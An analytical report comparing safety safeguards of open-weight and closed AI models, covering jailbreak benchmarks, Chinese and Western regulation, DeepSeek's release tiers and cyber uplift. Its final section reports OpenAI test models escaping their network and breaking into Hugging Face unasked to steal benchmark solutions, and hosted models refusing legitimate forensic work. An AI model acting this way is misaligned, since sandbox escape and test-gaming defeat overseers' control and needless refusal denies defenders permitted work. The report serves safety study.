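If openness matters more than origin, Western open-weight models should resemble Chinese ones and differ from Western closed models. Testing this requires models from all four combinations of origin and openness, but few benchmarks include them all.

*Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, gives safety scores from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) measures how often jailbreaks succeed, so lower is safer. Together they cover at least one model in each cell.

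| | Closed weights | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Western, safety score** | GPT-5 0.93; Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.90; Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.74; Grok 4 0.40 | Llama 4 Maverick 0.71 |
| **Western, jailbreak success** | Claude models close to 0%; Gemini 2.5 Flash above 30% | Llama 4 Maverick above 30% |
| **Chinese, safety score** | No result | Qwen3 (235B) 0.79; GLM-4.5-Air 0.55; DeepSeek R1 0.48 |
| **Chinese, jailbreak success** | ByteDance's Doubao models apparently below 5% | DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale 45.3% |

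Safety scores vary more among the Western closed models than between the group averages. The Western closed models average 0.74, compared with 0.71 for Llama 4 and 0.61 for the three Chinese models. But Grok 4, a Western closed model, scored lower than any of the Chinese models, and Qwen3, a Chinese model, scored higher than Gemini and Llama 4.

Two of the groups are small. Llama 4 is the only Western open-weight model, and Doubao is the only closed Chinese family. Earlier results for Alibaba's closed Qwen-Max are inconclusive. Qwen-Max resisted attacks much better than Alibaba's open-weight QwQ-32B on CNSafe, but did worse than DeepSeek-R1 under Huang and colleagues' jailbreaks. The closed models may also have had filters.

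Young's figures for the unaltered models add some evidence on Western open-weight models. The models were similar in size and all ran from downloaded weights on the same prompts. The newer Qwen, the only Chinese model of the four, refused 89.9%, compared with 89.3% for Gemma, 84.1% for Olmo and 73.6% for Mistral. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar overlap between Qwen, Gemma and Llama in agent hijacking. Neither comparison tests jailbreaks on the largest Chinese models, where the clearest failures have occurred.

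The strongest evidence that openness matters is a comparison of two models from the same company. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b carried out harmful instructions in 70.0% of attacks when they came from the user and in 32.8% when they were hidden in data. It was substantially less safe than every closed model in the test, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It was better at refusing openly malicious code than credential theft presented as routine work, a weakness it shares with GLM-5.2. Nationality can't explain the gap between the two OpenAI models, but gpt-oss is also older, and GPT-5.2 may have had filters.

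*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found a median violation rate of 23.7% for 26 closed models and 72.8% for 46 open-weight models. Size and release date also affected safety, so openness doesn't account for the whole difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old closed model, had a violation rate of 93.3%.

*DeepSight* (2026), by contrast, found very similar safety rates on text for the open and closed models it tested, and a clear gap only when requests included images. Perhaps most recent models have learned to refuse harmful requests written in plain text, so these no longer separate the two groups. Harm is more difficult to recognise in agent tasks, images and deliberate attacks, where closed models seem to have a bigger advantage.

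Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) also found that Claude Opus 4.8 outperformed all three open-weight models, one of them from the American company Nvidia. Ubicloud, a cloud company, paid for the study, and a single closed model can't represent the others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (Europe). Those grades cover company practices and don't measure refusals.

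On balance, having open weights seems to predict weak safeguards better than the developer's country does, but some of the apparent effect comes from missing filters and from smaller or older models. The company that trained the model is a better predictor than either.

### What trained refusal still does

Trained refusal can't stop a person who is able and willing to alter the weights, or to find a copy that someone else has altered. Most users are unable or unwilling to do either. Someone who asks an unaltered copy of Qwen or Gemma for a virus will usually get a refusal, and may well give up. Few people own a machine that could run an altered copy of the largest models.

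Trained refusal matters more to companies that deploy open-weight models. Suppose a bank runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers to answer customers. The bank has no reason to remove the refusals, and a malicious customer can send messages but can't edit the weights. If the bank hasn't installed a guard model, trained refusal is the main thing preventing its assistant from helping with a fraud. CAISI's tests of bare weights, including its tests of how GLM-5.2 responds to jailbreaks, match this situation well.

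The bank could weaken this protection by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that further training, even on harmless material, made models more likely to help with harmful requests. A company that trains a model on its own documents should retest the model's refusals. It can also limit the damage by restricting which files and tools an agent can use. Hall quotes Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*: "Safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model."

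Commercial hosts also benefit from a model's own refusals, because their filters miss some harmful requests. In a hypothetical example, a filter lets through 10% of harmful requests and the model answers a fifth of those, so 2% of harmful requests get help. If the host ran a copy with its refusals removed, nearly 10% would. Real jailbreaks narrow that difference, since wording that gets past the filter may also get past the model.

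DeepSeek has begun to treat the hosted and downloaded versions of its models as separate risks. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), the company acknowledged in its policy of 3 December 2026 that the guardrails on its servers don't come with the weights. It will run tests without those guardrails on every model it plans to release openly. These tests will measure what an ordinary deployer receives, but if they use only the unaltered weights, they will miss what the model does after someone removes its refusals.

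## Rules, testing and release decisions in China and the West

DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 is voluntary. Chinese law mainly regulates the content that AI services produce for people in China, and covers much less of what people abroad can do with downloaded weights. American and European law also leaves most decisions about releasing weights to developers, although the European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to assess the risks.

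### Registration of public AI services in China

Before offering a chatbot to the public in China, a company must file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and meet its standards. According to China Media Project, the standards that took effect in November 2025 require developers to guard against 31 listed risks and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which they must update at least once a month.

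The list begins with violations of "core socialist values", which include undermining national unity and endangering national security. A set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. The list also includes some dangers that developers outside China would recognise.

A 2024 version of the standard required a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second set included questions about China's political system and history, so a developer couldn't pass by making its model refuse everything political. This gives developers a reason to train approved answers instead of refusals, which may help explain why Frank found newer Qwen models answering sensitive questions with the Communist Party's account.

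The filing rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so someone who downloads Qwen in Brazil doesn't have to file anything. The content rules still affect models used abroad, because developers usually train one model for both markets. When China Media Project used OpenRouter to ask DeepSeek's R1-0528 in English about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, the model named none and praised the government's work to preserve ethnic cultures.

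Researchers from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have also criticised the system, pointing to its opaque filing process and the risks of exempting open-source AI without proper monitoring, according to CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China’s Growing AI Oversight* (2025).

The Chinese state has mostly issued guidance on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In September 2026 a national standards committee published a framework that discusses models deceiving their testers and escaping from isolated computers. The framework sets no binding thresholds for the most powerful models (Antipov, *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, 2026), and developers have no legal duty to test for dangerous capabilities. In an interview cited in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), the law professor Zhang Linghan likewise describes a system without compulsory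 regular red-teaming (testing by simulated attack). The regulator's standard does use the word, but to mean putting the bank of questions to the model.

### Voluntary commitments and Chinese safety tests

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, promising to look for severe threats through red-teaming and to be transparent about their most advanced models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the text very similar to the Seoul Commitments, which OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and Zhipu had signed seven months earlier. Carnegie saw a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers.

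China Media Project is more sceptical. It thinks "safety" in the pledge probably includes political control, because ten of the 17 signatories also contributed to the regulator's standard. The two readings are compatible, since a company can worry about both biological weapons and discussion of Tiananmen. But the pledge's wording can't show how much effort a company puts into either.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, has tested models since 2024. In July 2025 it published safety ratings for 15 models as part of its work on code-writing models. Nine were from Qwen, four from GLM and two from DeepSeek.

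| CAICT's rating | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

CAICT, a state-affiliated institute, was therefore willing to give Chinese models poor marks. But ChinAI notes that CAICT withholds the models' names in most of its results, so buyers can't use those results to choose a model. CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it. A 200% rise is a tripling, which could mean an increase from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%.

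CAICT invited companies to register their models for its 2026 round, with tests in June and July and certificates afterwards. Companies with weak models can presumably choose not to register. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities have also started building a separate safety benchmark to address concerns including data leaks and false answers.

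The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory first published in July 2025, is closer to what Western developers use. It sets "red lines", levels of risk that nobody should accept, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings. A model past a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release, and a model past a red line should not be deployed. When the Shanghai laboratory applied the framework to Chinese and Western models in 2025, it found none past a red line. Most were past the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory couldn't rule out the same for biology and chemistry. The framework is not law, but DeepSeek has now borrowed from it.

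### How many Chinese releases came with published tests

According to news reports in October 2026, only nine of 857 Chinese model releases had a public risk assessment beforehand. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, counted releases by nine developers from 2021 to 15 September 2026. According to Antipov, it counted published results on harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities as risk assessments if they concerned a specific version of a model.

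| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results for the specific model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Results for the specific model, at any time | 31 | 3.6% |
| No published safety results | 813 | 94.9% |
| All releases | 857 | 100% |

That definition is clear enough to use, but "risk assessment" is too strong a name for what the nine releases had. Only four of the nine documents covered how the model behaves, and only three tested abilities useful for cyberattacks or biological harm. Another 16 releases got their results after launch, with a median delay of 42 days. (That leaves six of the 31 without a clear date.)

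The count doesn't show how many models the companies tested, because they could have run tests privately, as China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) also notes. According to Digitimes, DeepSeek privately evaluated its systems for the most serious risks. Experts told Digitimes that Chinese companies are discreet because Beijing is wary of AI, whereas American companies publish risk reports partly to help raise money.

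The count also gives no Western figure for comparison. It covers five years of releases, many of them presumably small or minor models, and a count of every Llama, Gemma and Mistral release might also find many without published results of their own. The low rate of publication is a problem for anyone who has to choose a Chinese model, but it doesn't show that Chinese developers test less than Western developers of open-weight models.

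### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek's 12-page policy summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Hosted services and open weights need separate approvals, so a model that DeepSeek clears for its app doesn't automatically qualify for download. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) lists three questions that evaluators have to answer for each area: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that type of release reduce the risk enough.

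DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models, separately in each of the four areas, because a model with average overall scores could still be among the most dangerous in one of them. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) sets out the three tiers.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Release allowed after the usual assessment |
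| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | An analysis against red lines, safeguards that preferably still work after release, tests without guardrails, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee. DeepSeek must also consider releasing in stages |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | No release unless the red-line analysis finds a margin of safety, which DeepSeek records internally |

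L3 releases also need the committee's approval. If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 魏 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线*.

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a cyber test and the best closed model scores 75. A new DeepSeek model that scores 65 would be in L2. If Moonshot had released the weights of a model that scored 66 a week earlier, the DeepSeek model would drop to L1 and no longer need a red-line analysis. Companies could then follow each other to higher scores in small steps, none of which looks like much of a change. DeepSeek plans to record a release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which could help stop this gradual increase, but only if somebody acts on the record.

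L3 may not restrict much for now. V4 Pro was about eight months behind American models in CAISI's general tests, and a model that far behind would normally fall into one of the lower tiers. L2 probably matters more, because DeepSeek's models are often close to the best open-weight ones.

Much of the policy depends on judgement that outsiders can't check. It has no fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish its full analyses of the safety margin, as ChinaTechNews points out. The ethics committee has at least seven members from departments that include product and operations as well as safety and law, and it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also promises to keep the staff who evaluate models independent of those who manage releases. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. 程 asks how DeepSeek will measure the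 safety margin and whether it will continue the tests without guardrails.

The policy relies partly on licences and terms of use that cover the four kinds of harm. That promise already looks weak, because DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and a stricter licence wouldn't deter criminals anyway.

DeepSeek had already paid Concordia AI to test V4 Pro with and without guardrails, and the unfavourable results became public, which is a better sign. DeepSeek has also promised to use future model cards (the documents that accompany a release) to summarise its evaluations, including outside ones, and explain why it released the model. Outsiders can check at the next release whether it has kept this promise.

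### What Western developers tested before releasing weights

OpenAI's preparation for gpt-oss in August 2025 is the most useful comparison, because OpenAI tested what could happen if someone deliberately altered the weights. It trained gpt-oss-120b further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, assuming that a well-equipped attacker would do the same. It then compared the altered model with closed and open-weight models.

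The altered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which was below the "high" risk level in OpenAI's safety framework. In biology, it was at most slightly better than existing open-weight models, some of which were Chinese. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. OpenAI thus used much the same two benchmarks that DeepSeek adopted 16 months later. The published accounts of DeepSeek's policy don't mention altering the model in this way, so OpenAI's test seems closer to the worst case.

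OpenAI tested what gpt-oss could do after someone had removed its refusals, not whether the refusals would withstand attack. The refusals usually failed when other testers attacked them directly. A developer can reasonably release a model with weak refusals if the model can't do much harm without them.

Before releasing Llama 3.1 in 2024, Meta tested whether the model helped people plan or carry out attacks more than the internet did. In one study, 62 employees, half of them experts, attempted simulated cyberattacks with and without the model. In another, pairs of people had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Meta found no significant benefit from Llama in either study. With so few people, though, the studies could easily have missed a modest benefit, and today's models are far more capable.

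Western developers of open-weight models have differed as much in their testing as Chinese developers have in their models' resistance to attack. Google tested Gemma 3 in 2025 for misuse in making harmful substances, because the model had become better at science, and judged the risk low. Mistral, by contrast, released its first instruction-following model in 2023 with a note that it had no moderation mechanisms. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss was unusually thorough and does not represent the Western norm.

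### What American and European law requires

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. All such companies have duties on copyright and must describe their training data. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies that offer open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the models pose systemic risk.

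A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed it in 2025. Meta refused but is still bound by the law. The code lists four systemic risks, and DeepSeek's policy lists almost the same four. Both also call for a safety margin. DeepSeek may have had European customers and regulators in mind, but it could equally have modelled its policy on the Concordia–Shanghai framework, which covers similar topics.

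In 2025, no general federal law in the United States required developers to test a model before releasing its weights. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new frontier model when they deploy it. It doesn't require them to get the state's permission before deployment.

| | China | European Union | California |
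|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | File public services and control their content | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and reports |
| Who has it | Providers of services to the public in China | Providers of the most powerful models offered in the EU | The largest frontier developers |
| Does it cover open weights offered abroad? | Generally not | Yes, if the model is offered in the EU | Yes, for developers covered by the law |
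| Is official clearance needed before release? | Yes, for public services | No | No |

### Whether the rules explain the measured differences

China requires developers to control what their models write about Taiwan or Xinjiang, which is consistent with Chinese models refusing such requests far more often than American ones. The rules explain less well why refusal rates vary so much between Chinese companies' models, since all the companies have the same duties.

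They may also help explain why DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nearly every plain harmful request but failed almost completely under attack. A developer that has to pass a fixed bank of questions has a strong reason to train its model to refuse plain requests, but less reason to prepare it for jailbreaks, which attackers keep changing. But American law doesn't require resistance to jailbreaks either. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held up in FAR.AI's July 2026 test, while models from Google and xAI, which work under the same law, did not.

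Company policy seems to explain more of the difference on weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted written frameworks that treated biological and cyber abilities as a reason for stronger safeguards years before DeepSeek published its own. That could be why closed American models answered far fewer of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than GLM-5.2 did, although their filters may also have contributed. But a framework doesn't guarantee strong safeguards, since Google had one too and Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards were still easy to break.

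European law can't yet explain much about the safety behaviour of Western open-weight models. Mistral is based in the EU, but Mistral Small refused fewer harmful prompts than the newer Qwen in Young's test. The EU duty to reduce systemic risk probably doesn't cover a model that small.

### The debate in China on restricting open releases

In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", and in the same speech he called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing therefore hadn't settled whether to allow open-weight models, although some observers concluded that it had. Officials can stop a release, so Webster infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that they didn't consider the risk unacceptable.

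China has commercial reasons to keep releasing weights. Open models have put Chinese technology into products around the world and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. They also help start-ups attract investors and staff. American chip controls make it hard for Chinese developers to serve all their users while training the next model, and users who run the weights elsewhere reduce the computing power developers need to serve them.

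Some developers also make a political argument. In a viral post in September 2026, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that the most advanced AI should be "supplied to everyone, in an open and cheap way" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Liu feared a future in which a few companies keep the best AI for themselves, and singled out Anthropic.

The main arguments for restricting model releases concern cyberattacks and biological weapons. Mark Witzke, who studies US–China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China might come to see its leading models as too dangerous to release, especially with open weights. The comparison was with Anthropic's Mythos, which the company at first restricted to selected American organisations because it could find and exploit software flaws. Webster agrees that cyber threats to China's own interests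 could change Beijing's position.

Webster thinks political dissent is a less likely reason. A dissident could in theory run an open model at home, but the most capable ones can require millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. The dissident would still have to reach other people through Chinese platforms that check users' identities and monitor their posts. The political training in the model's weights is another obstacle.

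DeepSeek's policy allows the company to keep its most capable model on its own servers and release the weights of a weaker one, as a compromise between full openness and a ban. Users abroad would then have to choose between sending their data to DeepSeek and running an older or less capable model themselves.

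## Whether weaker refusals in open-weight models add to misuse

Keeping a model's weights private, or training it to refuse more often, prevents harm only if the people this stops can't do the same thing some other way. The usual measure is marginal risk, the amount a release adds to what a bad actor could already do. If someone's chance of carrying out a particular attack is P₀ before the release and P₁ afterwards, the marginal risk is P₁ − P₀. The total harm also depends on how many people try and how much damage each successful attack does.

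Capability, access and safeguards all affect the result. In the invented example below, a novice wants to break into a small company's network.

| New release | What the novice could already use | Chance before | Chance after | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak open-weight model that never refuses | Ordinary hacking tools | 2% | 2% | None |
| Capable open-weight model that never refuses | Ordinary hacking tools | 2% | 12% | 10 points |
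| The same capable model, but the novice can't afford to run it and no host offers it | Ordinary hacking tools | 2% | 2% | None |
| The same capable model | A closed model of similar ability that is cheap to jailbreak | 10% | 12% | 2 points |

A model that answers every harmful request doesn't add to misuse if it isn't capable enough to help. The example leaves out people who would have succeeded anyway. A release may save them time or let them attack more targets, which could do more damage than a few novices succeeding for the first time.

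P₀ also rises with every release, so each new model looks less dangerous when compared with its predecessor than when compared with a world where nobody had released any of these models.

### Kimi K3 in a simulated company network

In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested how far Kimi K3 could get through the 32 steps of their simulated network attack. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens.

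| Model | Weights | Average step reached | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model before Kimi K3 | Open | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading American models, filters off | Closed | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and has already given it access.

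Anyone who runs the weights themselves gets all of this ability, because Kimi K3 didn't refuse the work, no provider filter checks it, and no company can close the account. The American models got much further, but they were tested with their filters off, and the public can't use them that way. In July 2026, a criminal's realistic alternatives were GLM-5.2 or a closed model with its filters on, perhaps with a jailbreak. Compared with GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 added about six steps and some chance of finishing. It may have added less compared with a jailbroken closed model, but the institutes didn't measure how far such a model would get.

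A model that gets only halfway through an attack is usually more useful to an expert than to a novice. An expert could take over where the model stalls and still save hours on a job that normally takes about 20 hours, while a novice would usually be stuck.

One success in ten runs is also a very rough measurement, consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is 10% and the runs are independent, seven runs give about a 52% chance of at least one success. Someone who has downloaded the weights can keep trying for as long as they can pay for the computing.

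That calculation assumes that failure has no consequences, as was the case in the simulation, which had no defenders, defensive software or penalty for setting off alerts. Its designers had also included a route to the end. In a real network, a failed run might alert somebody. Suppose half of the failed runs do, and the company then shuts the attacker out for good. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding would be 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.45), or about 18%, even with unlimited runs. Nobody knows the right figure for a real company, and some networks may have no usable route at all.

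Kimi K3 was weaker still at building exploits. It scored 32% on the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but never produced an exploit that could run an attacker's code on the target. The most capable models produced such exploits for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3's willingness to attempt this work therefore added little for anyone who needed a finished browser exploit.

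### How long closed models stay ahead

Newer open-weight models have reduced that limitation. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back its weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai had trained the model specifically on such tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

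In Z.ai's own tests, reported in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%. The institutes had also measured GLM-5.2 at 24%, so their figures are probably comparable with Z.ai's. If so, GLM-5.3 far surpassed Kimi K3 within about six weeks. It also scored slightly higher than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws, but remained behind both at exploiting them.

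GLM-5.3 has also produced exploits for widely used software. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes in Firefox into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. These exploits need only a single click from the victim.

That result complicates a common argument for releasing powerful models to defenders first. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, and the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. But finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix, and publishing the fix can help an attacker who has GLM-5.3. By September, Fasano and colleagues judged GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, to be strong at building complete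 exploits by itself.

Closed models still have a lead. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures it by finding when a closed model first matched GLM-5.3's score on a combined cyber index. In the summer, the British institute estimated the lead at four to seven months. The two estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap has grown.

AISI's estimate was a range because the result depended on task length. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has fewer networks than short tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

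AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Weak refusals matter more as this period gets shorter. A model six months behind may help attackers exploit flaws that many companies haven't fixed yet, whereas defenders will already be familiar with what a model two years behind can do, even if it never refuses a request.

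Hardware requirements still limit who can benefit from open weights. KIberblick puts the minimum memory for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes, many times what an ordinary computer has. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per parameter. A state agency or a rich ransomware gang can buy or rent the necessary hardware, but most other people would have to use a commercial host.

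Where a host offers these models, they can be very cheap. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 runs with V4 Pro for the price of one Opus run. However, V4 Pro didn't get as far, and extra runs help little if a model keeps stalling at the same step.

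### What an answer to a biology question is worth

The evidence on biology is thinner. GLM-5.2 answered far more of CAISI's sensitive questions than the American models did, but CAISI didn't check whether the answers were right, and confident wrong answers might waste an attacker's time.

GLM-5.2's extra answers are unlikely to be mostly nonsense, because the model probably knows a good deal of biology. It scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics, compared with 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad-style science problems, it scored 74.5%, while the American models scored between 79% and 83%. On SaferAI's biology tasks, it was only a few months behind leading closed models, according to The Next Web.

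If a correct answer also appears in a textbook, anyone who can use a library can already find it, so the model adds almost nothing and P₁ − P₀ is close to zero. Someone planning misuse would still need materials, equipment, practical skill and enough time to work unnoticed. A model adds most when it can diagnose a failed experiment or supply practical knowledge that books leave out. Counting answers to single questions doesn't test either ability well.

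An uplift study tests this more directly. Researchers randomly divide novices into two groups and give both a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills to a dangerous one. One group can use the internet and existing models, and the other can also use the new model with its refusals removed. The difference between the groups' success rates estimates the marginal risk for that task. If the new model kept its refusals, the difference would depend on both its ability and how often it refused.

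Such studies need many participants. If a model doubled novices' success rate from 5% to 10%, researchers would need about 435 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Meta's study of Llama 3.1 was far too small to do this and tested planning instead of laboratory work. OpenAI's tests of an altered gpt-oss came closer to measuring marginal risk, but measured the model's ability rather than what a novice could achieve with it. Neither result can be applied to GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, which are much newer.

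GLM-5.2's high answer rate is a reason to run an uplift study, but it doesn't measure how many more people could make a weapon. The size of any added risk is much less certain in biology than in cybersecurity, where testers can at least watch the model attempt the attack.

### Documented misuse

Attackers have used both open-weight and closed models. An online wiki's page, *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, says Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a China-linked group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 targets. The same page describes a single operator who used two AI platforms together to attack nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks, on a scale that would previously have required a team. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentions a September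 2026 revelation that Claude, a closed model, had been used in ways that could support biological weapons work.

Several reports from the summer of 2026 involve DeepSeek. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek's models to coordinate attacks on organisations in Asia. *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Chinese state-linked groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for mundane tasks and to develop advanced malware. The increase may have other causes. Stronger refusals would probably not prevent many of the mundane tasks, because they would look innocent to any model.

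The most useful case for comparing models is a hacking group that used both Claude Code and DeepSeek V4 Pro, for work that included adapting exploits and writing phishing pages. In June 2026, the security firm Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong containing attack programs, stolen source code and the group's own logs. The group had spied on government bodies in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan and had also targeted financial companies, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026).

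SC Media doesn't say why the group chose these models. If the group had cared only about weak refusals, it would have had little reason to use Claude. It may have given each model the tasks that model did best, or sent DeepSeek the requests that Claude refused. DeepSeek was also far cheaper. Availability could also matter for attackers in China, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sells its models there, although some attackers clearly get access anyway.

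Privacy is another possible motive, but only for attackers who run the weights themselves. Using DeepSeek through its own service leaves records with DeepSeek, just as using Claude leaves records with Anthropic. A report that an attacker "used DeepSeek" therefore doesn't show that open weights made any difference. These cases also don't show that attackers chose a model because it refused less, since price, availability and familiarity explain the choice at least as well.

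Misuse of closed models is easier to detect, so counting cases wouldn't settle whether weaker refusals in open-weight models add to misuse. A host can search its records for suspicious accounts, as Anthropic can with Claude. When people run downloaded weights themselves, nobody else has records of what they do, and investigators may learn of misuse only if the attacker leaves a server exposed. The published cases probably understate the misuse of open-weight models, but there is no good way to estimate by how much.

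### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is now used to argue for open-weight models, but the people involved give a more complicated account than many headlines do.

The attacker was a group of closed American models. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of attack skills. It had made them less likely to refuse cyber tasks and switched off the filters that normally block high-risk work. OpenAI (2026) explains that the models found a previously unknown flaw in software on its network and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions and, though nobody had told them to attack it, broke into its systems and took solutions from a production database.

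The models were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. The company reconstructed some 17,600 actions that took place between 9 and 13 July, according to its technical account, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. Its staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

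Hugging Face wanted AI agents to read the full log, which contained real attack commands and malicious code, to find out what the attacker had done. It first tried leading models through commercial services, whose guardrails blocked the requests. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) didn't name those models, but a later company report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

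The title of Wei's (2026) opinion piece, *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, gives GLM-5.2 more credit than Hugging Face does. Hugging Face says GLM-5.2 did the forensic analysis, which helped the company understand which credentials the attacker had reached. But it says its monitoring system discovered the attack. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity when OpenAI made contact.

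Strict refusals did hinder a defender here when time mattered. Hugging Face nevertheless wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised companies to choose and test, before an emergency, a capable model that they can run themselves. Besides avoiding refusals, it gave the reason that running GLM-5.2 locally kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials on the company's systems. With a closed model, that information would have had to leave those systems even if the model had answered every request.

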